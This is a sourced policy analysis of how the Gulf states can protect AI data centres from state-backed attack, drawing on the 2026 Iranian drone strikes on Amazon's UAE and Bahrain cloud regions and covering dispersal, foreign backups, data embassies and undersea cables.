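# How Gulf states can protect AI data centres from state-backed sabotage and cyberattack

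## Gulf AI data centres and the attacks of 2026

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power, cooling and network links that keep them running. The Gulf states, especially the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, aim to host some of the largest data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) outside the United States. They offer capital, land and cheap energy, while American companies supply the chips and much of the software. The market research firm Arizton counts about 115 existing data centres in the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Știrile ProTV cited this figure from CNN in *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

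These sites lie within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and the danger was known before the war. In June 2025, after the United States bombed Iran and Iran attacked an American base in Qatar, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, criticised the plan to build America's biggest data centres within easy reach of Iran and its proxies. He said some of the president's staff had not done their homework, the Polish newspaper Parkiet reported in *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). Nine months later, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

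### What the Gulf states are building

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. An AI campus is a group of data centres on one site, built mainly to train or run AI models, and the industry measures its size by electric power. The business news service EnterpriseAM reports that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 is leading the project, which is planned to cover 26 square kilometres and have 5 gigawatts (GW) of power, enough for a city like Miami. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW project that will cost roughly $30 billion and is already under construction. G42 is building it with partners including Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Khazna, G42's data centre division, told Bloomberg that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts (MW) in the last quarter of 2026. That is a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the whole campus, so the UAE can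 still change most of the design, and it is reconsidering whether to put everything on one site.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Atalan, in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, reports a target of about 6 GW by 2034. Humain's financing to date is up to $1.2 billion, for up to 250 MW. Nvidia also planned to ship 18,000 advanced chips for a 500 MW project with the company. In Qatar, the state-backed company Qai has formed a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture with the investment firm Brookfield. These figures can't be used to rank the three countries, because some measure power and others money or chips, and some are targets while others are signed contracts.

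The Gulf also has sites run by hyperscalers, the companies that provide cloud computing on a global scale. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a cloud region in Bahrain and another in the UAE when the war began. Microsoft has announced $15.2 billion of investment in the UAE through 2029 and scheduled a new Saudi region, Saudi Arabia East, to open to customers in November 2026. Amazon plans to make up to 50 MW available in Saudi Arabia's first AI zone by 2028. Oracle has regions in Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Jeddah and Riyadh, according to Johnson's *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble’s Pressure Point*, a partisan newsletter whose inventory of sites is more useful than its judgements.

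A cloud region is a provider's cluster of sites in one area. The provider divides it into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and networking, and designed to fail independently of the other zones. Each Amazon region has at least three zones. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon separates the zones "by a meaningful distance" but keeps them within 100 kilometres of each other, because data must pass between them with almost no delay. A customer who runs a service in two zones can keep it running if one fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing a single data centre would matter relatively little to Amazon, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

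Counts of data centres in the region vary with the source and what it includes. Johnson gives roughly 233, without defining his region, while Arizton gives 115. TeleGeography, in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, counts each separate site as a zone, but counts a Microsoft region without zones as a single zone. Any claim about the share of Gulf computing that an attack took offline therefore needs checking, especially because a count of buildings gives a small server room the same weight as a 200 MW hall.

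### The parts of a data centre

Servers stand in racks in long rooms called data halls. A high-voltage line brings electricity to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of switches and circuit breakers, then divides the supply among the halls. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators take over. Nearly all the electricity that servers consume turns into heat, so a data centre that draws 200 MW has to shed close to 200 MW of heat. Pumps circulate water or another coolant, which carries the heat, usually through chillers, to fans or cooling towers that release it outdoors. Fibre-optic cables connect the halls to one another, to other data centres and to undersea cables.

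Much of the equipment that the servers depend on is outdoors. Cooling units need open air, so operators put them on the roof or in a yard beside the building. Transformers usually stand outside because they give off heat and can catch fire, and generators and their fuel tanks are often outside too. The fibre runs underground for most of its length but enters the building at only a few points. An attacker can therefore shut down a data hall without damaging the servers. Analysts who spoke to CNN named the power supply and the data links as two weak spots. One analyst, Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS, said a fully powered data centre without reliable connections can become an isolated collection of hardware.

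Amazon says its data centres have redundant power, water, telecoms and internet connections. This protects against the failure of a pump or a power line, but an explosion or fire can disable the main supply and the backup together. Emergency responders may also shut off both. After the first strike in the UAE, the fire department cut power to the building and its generators.

The builders also did not plan for air attack. Chan notes that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are there to keep out intruders. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost lists further measures meant to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives, including blast-proof windows, doors that resist forced entry, and vehicle barriers. He said protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". The buildings are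 also hard to hide. Jones compares an average one to a Manhattan city block, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that they appear on Google Maps.

### The strikes on Amazon's sites

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, at about 4:30 p.m. local time, an Amazon data centre in the UAE caught fire. In its first status notice, Amazon attributed the fire to "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". When 404 Media asked about the outage for *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, Amazon would not confirm an Iranian attack and referred the reporters to its online dashboard.

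Amazon named the cause almost 36 hours after the first impact. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media, 2026) reproduces the company's notice of 4:19 p.m. Pacific time on 2 March, which attributed the damage in the UAE and Bahrain to drone strikes. Amazon wrote that two buildings in the UAE "were directly struck" and that a drone came down close to a third in Bahrain, damaging its infrastructure. It listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. Amazon's notice is better evidence of whether the weapons were drones or missiles than 404 Media's headline, which was published before the company had given a cause.

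Two of the three zones in the UAE region (mec1-az2 and mec1-az3) went offline. Bahrain lost one zone (mes1-az2) to what Amazon treated as a local power failure. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged the strikes to be the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* in Tom's Hardware. The ride-hailing and delivery service Careem stopped working. The payments firms Hubpay and Alaan reported trouble, as did three large banks, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Customers elsewhere in the world noticed little. Amazon had designed the regions to withstand the loss of one zone, but not strikes on several sites at once.

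The later events in Bahrain are harder to reconstruct. On the evening of 2 March, Amazon expected to need at least another day to restore power there and recommended that customers copy their data out of the region if they could, according to the notices archived in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). On 23 March, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region again. The company did not immediately say whether a drone had hit the site or come down nearby, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The w.media report *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* found no new event on the dashboard, which was last updated on 3 March. A short statement on Amazon's corporate site confirmed only that the conflict had disrupted the region.

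A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. Atalan describes this as a strike, and EnterpriseAM reports damage to a second site. Amazon used the vaguer word "disruption", according to The Times of Israel's article *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some reports count two Bahrain incidents and others imply three, depending on whether they count 23 March separately.

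Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew as its engineers saw more of the damage. On 30 April the company said that restoration in both countries would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 (both notices are quoted in Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). The UAE notice, which StatusGator reproduces under *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, also lists mec1-az1 as affected. Tom's Hardware had not counted that zone among the losses in March, so the disruption in the UAE region was at least wider than the first reports suggested.

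According to Atalan, shrapnel caused limited damage to an Oracle building in Dubai when air defences intercepted a projectile overhead. Even a successful interception can therefore damage buildings below.

Whether Iran was aiming at Amazon on 1 March is disputed. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force behind many of the strikes and threats of 2026, said it had targeted the Bahrain site because of American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Even Johnson, who takes Iran's threats very seriously, contrasts the March strikes with a future round that would be "deliberate, not incidental". The IRGC had reason to claim a success whether or not it had planned one. As Tom's Hardware reports it, the claim covers Bahrain, where the drone missed the building, but not the UAE, where two drones hit. Two direct hits on one company's sites on the same day do look deliberate,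 but Amazon's notices describe only the damage, and no independent investigation has established intent. Whatever Iran intended, data centres close to other targets need protection too, because a near miss was enough to disable the zone in Bahrain.

### The threats since March

Iran's later statements clearly identify data centres as targets, though accounts of the list differ. EnterpriseAM reports that in late March the IRGC named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and G42. Other accounts describe about 30 sites, or 29 in one version. Johnson describes two separate lists. In March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published some 30 locations belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. A few weeks later an IRGC channel named 17 American companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Boeing, General Electric and Tesla. If Johnson is right,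 the figure of about 30 refers to sites and the lower figures refer to companies, and G42, which is not American, may explain the difference between 17 and 18. His account reconciles the figures, but he is a weak source.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that, according to Johnson, identified Stargate UAE as a target and included a map of it. Atalan also reports an IRGC threat against the project. Stargate had not yet opened, so a strike would have destroyed construction work and perhaps chips, but would not have interrupted a running service.

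In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced on X that a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" was coming. Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet, gives the name as "Persian Gulf Data Management Authority". He advised governments, funds and firms in the region not to give finance, equity, land or energy to AI and data companies that aid invasions or the killing of children, and he promised "enforcement" against those who did. Neither version describes an organisation with staff or powers, and the post may have been only a slogan.

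In an interview that CNN published on 29 November, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council since August, said that if President Trump resumed the war, Iran would target the data centres that American companies are building in the region. He said this would set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century", worse than that of 1929. "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet," he added (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* (IBTimes UK) notes that he named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

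Few accepted Rezaei's economic argument. About six analysts told CNN that sustained attacks could seriously harm Gulf economies but would not bring down the American one. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, pointed out that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to hold around half of the global data centre market by 2030, and that Rezaei had offered no evidence for damage on the scale he described. These objections do not make a strike less likely. Iran could wreck a campus without causing a depression, and the Gulf state that had paid for the campus would bear much of the loss.

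Ghalibaf and Rezaei were also addressing different audiences. Ghalibaf told Gulf governments and investors what to withhold, so they could in principle comply. Rezaei threatened buildings in the Gulf to put pressure on Washington. Gulf states cannot meet his condition themselves, so the danger to them depends largely on what the United States does next.

### Kinds of attack and ways to defend

A hostile state can attack a data centre in three ways. The first is covert sabotage, in which its agents or people it has recruited do physical damage and hide who sent them. For example, an employee may disable a pump, a contractor may plant a device, or a ship may drag its anchor across a cable. The second is cyberattack, in which intruders use networks and software to steal data or an AI model, or to interfere with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as chillers,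 switchgear and generators. The third is open armed attack, in which a state or an allied force fires missiles or drones, and the attack is obvious even if nobody has yet claimed it.

A drone can hit a transformer yard, a saboteur can set a charge in it, and a false command can open its circuit breakers. All three may cut power to the data halls, but different people defend against each. Air forces deal with drones. Police, intelligence services and the operator's own security staff look for saboteurs, and the operator's engineers defend its networks, often with help from a national cyber agency. Some attacks are also harder to identify and attribute than others. Even in the middle of a war, Amazon took a day and a half to name drones as the cause of a fire. In peacetime, a deliberately disabled chiller could pass for an accident for much longer, and a government that cannot show who caused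 the failure will struggle to justify any response.

The damage to Amazon's sites in 2026 came from open armed attack, so the war offers much evidence about drones but very little about sabotage from inside a Gulf data centre. The attacks also hit cloud regions rather than AI campuses. Both depend on power, cooling and fibre, but a campus concentrates far more of each in one place. It also serves fewer customers, who may be able to pause a training run during an outage, while cloud customers such as banks need to keep processing payments.

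Defences work in four ways, whatever form the attack takes:

- They can stop the attack before it does harm. Interceptors and jammers do this against drones, and guards, background checks and network security do it against people and malicious software.
- They can let the site survive a hit, through thicker walls, buried equipment, or the spreading of computing over many places so that one strike removes only a little.
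- They can speed recovery, with copies of data in another country, spare transformers in a warehouse and staff who have rehearsed the repair.
- They can deter the attacker, either by denial, which means making success look unlikely, or by punishment, which means threatening a cost in return.

Most proposals in the Gulf fall under more than one of these. EnterpriseAM's security analysts suggest cheap options such as jamming equipment and nets, and expensive ones such as underground construction or missile defence modelled on Israel's Iron Dome. A net stops a drone, and if enough drones fail, the attacker may also choose other targets. Keeping copies of data abroad doesn't protect the building, but it reduces what an attacker gains by destroying it. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that duplicating data in different regions is the cheapest way to protect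 it. This works well for a bank's records, but it helps much less with a $30 billion campus whose value lies in its chips and power supply, which nobody can duplicate quickly.

The four ways also fail differently. Interception has to succeed nearly every time. A hardened building can withstand only so large a warhead, and an attacker can use a larger one. Recovery takes time, and Amazon found after the strikes on Bahrain that some recovery was impossible. Deterrence can collapse without warning because it depends on the judgement of leaders in another country. A Gulf government that relied on only one of the four would have to guess correctly what form the next attack would take.

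### The conflict in early December 2026

The war has paused and restarted several times without ending. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most Gulf oil, on 2 March, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April (National Herald, *Iran’s navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*). In June the two governments signed a memorandum and opened talks in Switzerland. ABC News reported on 23 June that Trump had announced there would be "no further Naval Blockade" (*Strait of Hormuz crossings nearly triple, Marine Traffic and Kpler data show*, 2026). The arrangement soon broke down after Iran fired on tankers that it accused of breaching it. On 14 July Trump reimposed the blockade and threatened Iranian power plants and bridges (The Straits Times, *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets*, 2026). American forces have occasionally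 struck Iranian targets since then, in operations that Washington calls limited or defensive. These strikes have all been less intense than the fighting in March and April.

On 1 December Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, though Qatar, a mediator, insisted that all parties were still communicating. Ghalibaf said the same day that Iran did not intend to start a pre-emptive war but would not tolerate the blockade indefinitely. IBTimes UK reported both men's remarks in *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. On 4 December Rezaei declared Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, CBS News reported in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The conditions include an end to the war, to sanctions and to the blockade. Trump said that new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. The Associated Press had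 reported that Prime Minister Netanyahu came close to ordering such strikes but held off because he lacked American support. His office called the report "total fake news". Rezaei tied his threat against data centres to American military action, and it is unclear from his reported words whether an Israeli attack alone would trigger it.

Saudi Arabia also faces attacks from the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls Yemen's capital. The Houthis resumed their attacks on the kingdom in July after a lull that followed a 2022 truce. Between September and 22 November they killed 26 people there, 23 of them in strikes on airports, according to Saudi authorities cited by Gulf News in *Saudi-led coalition intercept Houthi missile*. On 19 November an attack damaged several floors of the Riyadh tower that houses the Public Investment Fund, Humain's owner. A week later a projectile hit the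 Jazan oil refinery and killed a worker. On 28 November the Saudi-led coalition reported intercepting a cruise missile aimed at Riyadh, and the Houthis claimed strikes on the capital's airport and on two power stations in the south-west, according to The Irish Times in *Houthis claim attacks on Riyadh airport and energy sites in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

None of these reports describes a Houthi attack on a data centre. The claimed attacks on power stations still matter to anyone planning a data centre in Saudi Arabia, because it would rely on the same kind of power supply, and missiles come from the south-west as well as from across the Gulf. Around the beginning of December, the Houthis claimed a drone strike on a gas facility in Khamis Mushait, and a senior Houthi official said the movement had sent Oman a peace proposal to pass to the Saudis.

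## Spreading sites and keeping copies abroad

Dispersal means spreading computing over many sites so that no single strike removes much of it. Cloud providers already do this on a small scale by dividing a region into availability zones. But in March 2026, Iranian drone attacks took down two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region together, and the whole Bahrain region was out of service within about a month.

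Zones protect customers against fires and power cuts because such accidents usually stay in one place. A fire in a battery room does not affect a building 40 kilometres away with its own chillers and power supply. But an attacker can target several buildings at once, and the zones are too close together to make this much harder. They are at most 100 kilometres apart, a distance a propeller-driven attack drone covers in roughly half an hour. They are also in the same country, so a decision by Iran to attack that country can put all of them at risk.

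### How Amazon's zones failed

The third UAE zone, mec1-az1, was still running on 2 March, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two zones, according to the Amazon notices that Pingoru archived. Storage and database services that span a region usually keep copies in several zones, and many of them accept a change only when most of the copies agree. If two of three zones are down, no majority is left, and there is no way to confirm that the surviving zone's copy is the latest. Amazon's engineers had to change the software of S3, the company's main storage service, so that it could run on the remaining equipment.

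Kong, whose software manages traffic between applications, tried that day to move its Middle East service to other zones in Bahrain. The move stalled because "critical AWS services are not responding in that region", according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Amazon's notices listed only one damaged zone in Bahrain at the time. A spare zone is evidently of limited use if the software that starts and directs machines across the region has also failed.

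At 07:09 UTC on 2 March, Amazon told customers in Bahrain to use the region's other zones. Seventeen hours later, it recommended that customers throughout the Middle East back up their data and consider moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

Customers in Bahrain had about a month to act on this. On 26 March MongoDB, which runs databases on Amazon's cloud, reported in its status log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that customers could no longer modify their Bahrain databases. On 1 April it wrote that these databases were not operational and that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery options. Customers in the UAE could still move. Amazon dates the loss of the second Bahrain zone to April, but MongoDB's log suggests that the region was already failing in the last week of March.

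On 30 April Amazon said that billing in both regions remained suspended during repairs, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). It published its final assessment of the lost data on 15 September, in two notices on its outage page, the AWS Health Dashboard. In Bahrain, Amazon was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in this Region", as quoted by Help Net Security. It said the damage had spread over several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel. Multi-AZ services keep copies in more than one availability zone, so even customers who had paid for that protection could lose data.

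In the UAE, the permanent loss was confined to one zone, and Amazon was still trying to recover material in the other two, according to the notice that StatusGator reproduces. Amazon said most customers in both countries had restored their services elsewhere, but the press accounts give no figure for the rest. The physical cause of the later damage in Bahrain is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* attributes it to cruise missiles and adds that Iranian state media called the site "destroyed", whereas Amazon reported only a disruption.

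### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

When one event disables several supposedly independent systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A small calculation shows how much such an event changes the odds. Its inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk in the Gulf.

Suppose that a region has three zones and that each is down with probability *p* = 2%, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are down together is

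3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.001184, or about 0.12%.

If there is also a 5% chance of a war in which attacks disable each zone with probability one half, such a war would disable at least two of the three zones half the time. The total chance of losing two or more zones is then 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%, which is 22 times the 0.12% risk without a war. Nearly all of this risk comes from the war, so more reliable generators or chillers would hardly reduce it.

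The same inputs show where an extra copy of the data helps most. The table gives the chance that no copy is available, assuming a copy abroad escapes the war and is otherwise as reliable as one in a zone.

| Where the copies are | No chance of war | 5% chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Three zones in one region | 0.0008% | 0.63% |
| Four zones in one region | 0.00002% | 0.31% |
| Three zones and one site abroad | 0.00002% | 0.013% |

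A fourth copy is equally useful at home or abroad if there is no war. In a war, a fourth local zone halves the risk, while a copy abroad divides it by 50. Local defences also help. If they cut the chance of losing each zone in a war from 50% to 20%, the chance of losing two or more falls from 2.6% to about 0.6%. The example still understates the risk because it treats the hits within a war as independent, whereas an attacker set on destroying one company's sites will keep firing at those that survive.

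### The UAE's redesign

The UAE began to review its data centre plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 11 September. Reuters spoke to six anonymous people familiar with the matter, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the 5 GW project would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi.

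The first phase, the 1 GW Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Two of the sources expected the rest to be spread over several locations. Officials were also considering building underground, keeping the most sensitive data at mountain sites, and installing interceptors and jammers at the data centres. Another source mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

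G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards. It neither confirmed nor denied the move to a network, since it could build the first phase on schedule and change its plans for the other four gigawatts. In late October EnterpriseAM still described the dispersal plan as not final.

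By the sources' account, a fifth of the planned capacity would still be in one place. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site, Stargate, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. A drone that misses the base, or debris from an interception above it, could land on the campus. Spreading the later phases would limit what the UAE could lose in a single attack, but it would not protect the part already under construction.

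Officials may also not yet know exactly what tenants of the later phases will want. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the complex but had signed no lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. A tenant that mainly answers users' requests could accept several smaller sites more easily than one that trains very large models.

### What dispersal costs

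Every additional site needs its own fence, guards, substation, backup generators, cooling plant and fibre connections. Guarding costs more because splitting the same area across several sites lengthens the total perimeter. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 20 kilometres, while five equal square sites with the same total area have a combined perimeter of about 46 kilometres. The grid operator must bring high-voltage lines to five places, and the owner has to hold spare parts at each site or move them around the country in wartime.

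Dispersal also makes it more likely that an attack will put at least one site out of action. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each site has a 10% chance of being put out of action during a war. A state with a single campus then has a 10% chance of losing all its capacity. With five sites of equal size that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.001%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 41%. The average loss is 10% of capacity in both cases, so dispersal is worthwhile only if the remaining sites can carry on without the one that is lost.

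Dispersed sites can keep most of the computing running after an attack only if they share few dependencies. Five data centres on one transmission line could all lose power when a drone hits a single substation, and five sites run from one control room could all fail after one cyberattack. An attacker with hundreds of drones may also be able to reach every site. Dispersal would still force that attacker to use more weapons and find more targets, but it would no longer guarantee that most of the computing survives.

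### Training and serving across several sites

AI companies use data centres for two main kinds of work, and spreading sites out affects each differently. The first, serving, means running a finished model to answer users. Each request needs only a small group of chips, so an operator can put complete copies of the model at several sites and send each user to one that is working. A signal in optical fibre covers 200 kilometres in about one millisecond, a delay that someone waiting a second or more for an answer will not notice.

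Training is harder to divide. Thousands of chips work on the same model, and in the usual method they must combine their results after every step before any can continue. For a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each, a full exchange involves about 2 terabytes. Sending that in one direction between two sites would take 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second. If the computation for each step took 10 seconds, the chips would spend more time waiting for the network than computing. These numbers are also illustrative, and a faster link or a compressed exchange would shorten the wait.

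Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the other groups'. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) describes a version that sends the parameters in portions, continues training during the exchange and transmits numbers at lower precision. It reached similar quality with about one hundredth of the bandwidth, on models with billions of parameters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) found that DiLoCo's performance held up predictably as models grew. Neither paper tested DiLoCo on a frontier model at gigawatt scale.

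Companies are also building links between sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its new AI site in Atlanta would work with one in Wisconsin over a dedicated fibre network. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI (2025) sketched a 10 GW training run across sites spread over thousands of kilometres and judged it technically feasible. Epoch AI still expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, because a single large site is simpler to run.

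The distances within the UAE are much shorter than those in either example, so slower links should not rule out a national network. Losing a site in the middle of a run is a more serious difficulty. If the run is tightly synchronised, all the other sites stop until engineers reorganise the work. The engineers can then restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, if a recent one exists elsewhere. Looser methods such as DiLoCo could let the remaining groups continue with less delay. However, each additional copy of a checkpoint gives spies another opportunity to steal the model.

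### Copies in other countries

A copy abroad can be anything from a backup to a complete second service. A nightly backup is cheap, but it may be almost a day out of date when the main site fails, and engineers need time to rebuild the service from it. In live failover, a second set of machines holds current data and takes over when the first fails, which can keep interruptions very short. But the customer pays for capacity that may be partly idle, and a database will run more slowly if it has to wait for confirmation from another continent before completing each payment.

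Customers who had spread their data across sites or kept copies abroad fared better in the outages of March 2026. MongoDB forecast "little to no impact" for users whose databases spanned several regions, but warned that databases held only in the UAE might be fully unavailable. Amazon likewise reported that most of its customers recovered by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

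Atalan reports that Indian data centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity in a couple of weeks, and that Amazon and Microsoft explored ways to redirect work from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Oman to India and Singapore. The inquiries may not lead to contracts, but they suggest that some Gulf customers looked for safety outside the region before any government had organised it.

Data-residency rules can prevent organisations from keeping copies abroad. They require certain data to stay within a country's borders, usually so that its courts and regulators can control it. The UAE central bank's outsourcing rules, for example, require banks to keep their master records in the country, and a 2019 federal law restricts the storage of health data abroad, with exceptions. A bank that obeyed such a rule strictly would have had every copy inside the war zone. Amazon acknowledged the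 problem when it told customers to pick a new region "as appropriate for your latency and data residency requirements".

Before a war, governments can decide which records may leave the country, how they must be encrypted, and who can authorise an emergency transfer. They can also let a bank hold encrypted copies abroad while the keys stay at home, though someone must then keep a second set of keys safe from the same attack. Waiting until an emergency to arrange this is risky. In Bahrain, all recovery options ended about 30 days after Amazon's first warning, and a large organisation can easily take that long to get legal approval and move its systems.

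### Data embassies

A data embassy holds one country's data in another country but, by agreement, under the first country's law. Estonia created the best-known example through a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, which hosts copies of important Estonian government databases. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the server space without Estonia's permission. Estonia can therefore keep a working copy of state records out of an invader's reach without giving up legal control of them.

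The Gulf states have mostly used the idea for the opposite purpose, to attract foreign data:

- Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 lets foreign customers keep data in Bahraini data centres under the law of their own country.
- Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. It provided for several kinds of data centre in which foreign law would apply, including some set up by treaty with another government.
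- The UAE and France agreed in February 2025 to develop "virtual data embassies" as part of a wider AI partnership that was meant to support computing in both countries.

Only the last of these clearly points towards keeping Emirati data in France under Emirati law, and it was a statement of intent. The Bahraini decree and the Saudi draft would bring more foreign data within range of Iranian weapons. Legal immunity binds the host government but does not protect data from drones. A foreign government that had kept its only copy in Amazon's Bahrain region would have lost it like any other customer.

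To protect its own data, a Gulf state needs the reverse agreement, with a host outside the likely area of war. It also has to consider who runs the servers, because American law can oblige an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A treaty with France or India would not remove that power, so a government worried about it would have to hold the encryption keys itself or use a different operator. A data embassy preserves only information. To replace a campus's computing as well, the host would need to set aside a great deal of power and many scarce chips.

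### Gulf states as one another's backup

Atalan proposes that the Gulf states rely on each other's infrastructure after an attack. If strikes disabled Amazon's sites in the UAE, for example, spare capacity in Saudi Arabia or Qatar could keep services going. He suggests the GCC start with joint drills, common rules for classifying data, and agreed procedures for rerouting traffic and restoring services. The arrangement would benefit from short distances and existing cooperation between the governments, and Arabic-language services could move without adding a long delay to every request. It would work well after a fire, an act of sabotage or a strike confined to one country.

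Moving from the UAE to Bahrain would have worked badly in March 2026. On 2 March, while Amazon's UAE region was failing, MongoDB told customers that their databases and backups in Bahrain should remain operational. Bahrain was a natural choice for customers who wanted to stay with Amazon and in the Gulf. Those who moved there and stayed would have been worse off, because Amazon later lost the whole Bahrain region but only one of the three UAE zones permanently.

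Iran attacked Gulf states because they host American forces, and that reason applies to several GCC members at once. Rezaei's threat against data centres also covers the region and depends on what the United States does. In terms of the earlier calculation, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are to some extent two zones exposed to the same war. Saudi Arabia also faces Houthi attacks from Yemen, which may or may not coincide with Iranian ones.

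A government that relied on a neighbour's data centres would also give that neighbour a means of pressure in a political quarrel. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders to it in 2017. They agreed to end the blockade in January 2021, but Bahrain and the UAE did not restore diplomatic relations until 2023. Even without a quarrel, a state that has promised spare computing capacity to a neighbour may need it at home when both are under attack.

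Atalan also recommends that Gulf funds build backup capacity outside the GCC, in the United States, India, Singapore, Turkey and parts of Europe. This capacity protects against a regional war, while backups within the GCC are best suited to smaller emergencies. A bank could keep a live copy in a neighbouring state for ordinary failures and a current backup in India or Europe for a war.

### The cables that all sites share

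Dispersed sites and foreign copies both depend on communications. Rezaei warned in October that Iran could attack cables across the region, along with data centres and AI facilities, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). Later that month, officials told Reuters that Iran had plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf if the war resumed, in a way that would also delay repairs. Iran has said it could target seven major internet cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

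A ship can cut a cable in shallow water by dragging its anchor, so an attacker doesn't need advanced weapons. Repair requires a specialised vessel that stays almost still for days, often with permission from the coastal state, and owners are reluctant to send one into a strait under fire. The Red Sea, the main route from the Gulf to Europe, has similar problems. Three cables there failed in early 2024, probably because a ship hit by the Houthis dragged its anchor across them, and repairs took months. In September 2025, further cuts near Jeddah slowed traffic on Microsoft's cloud.

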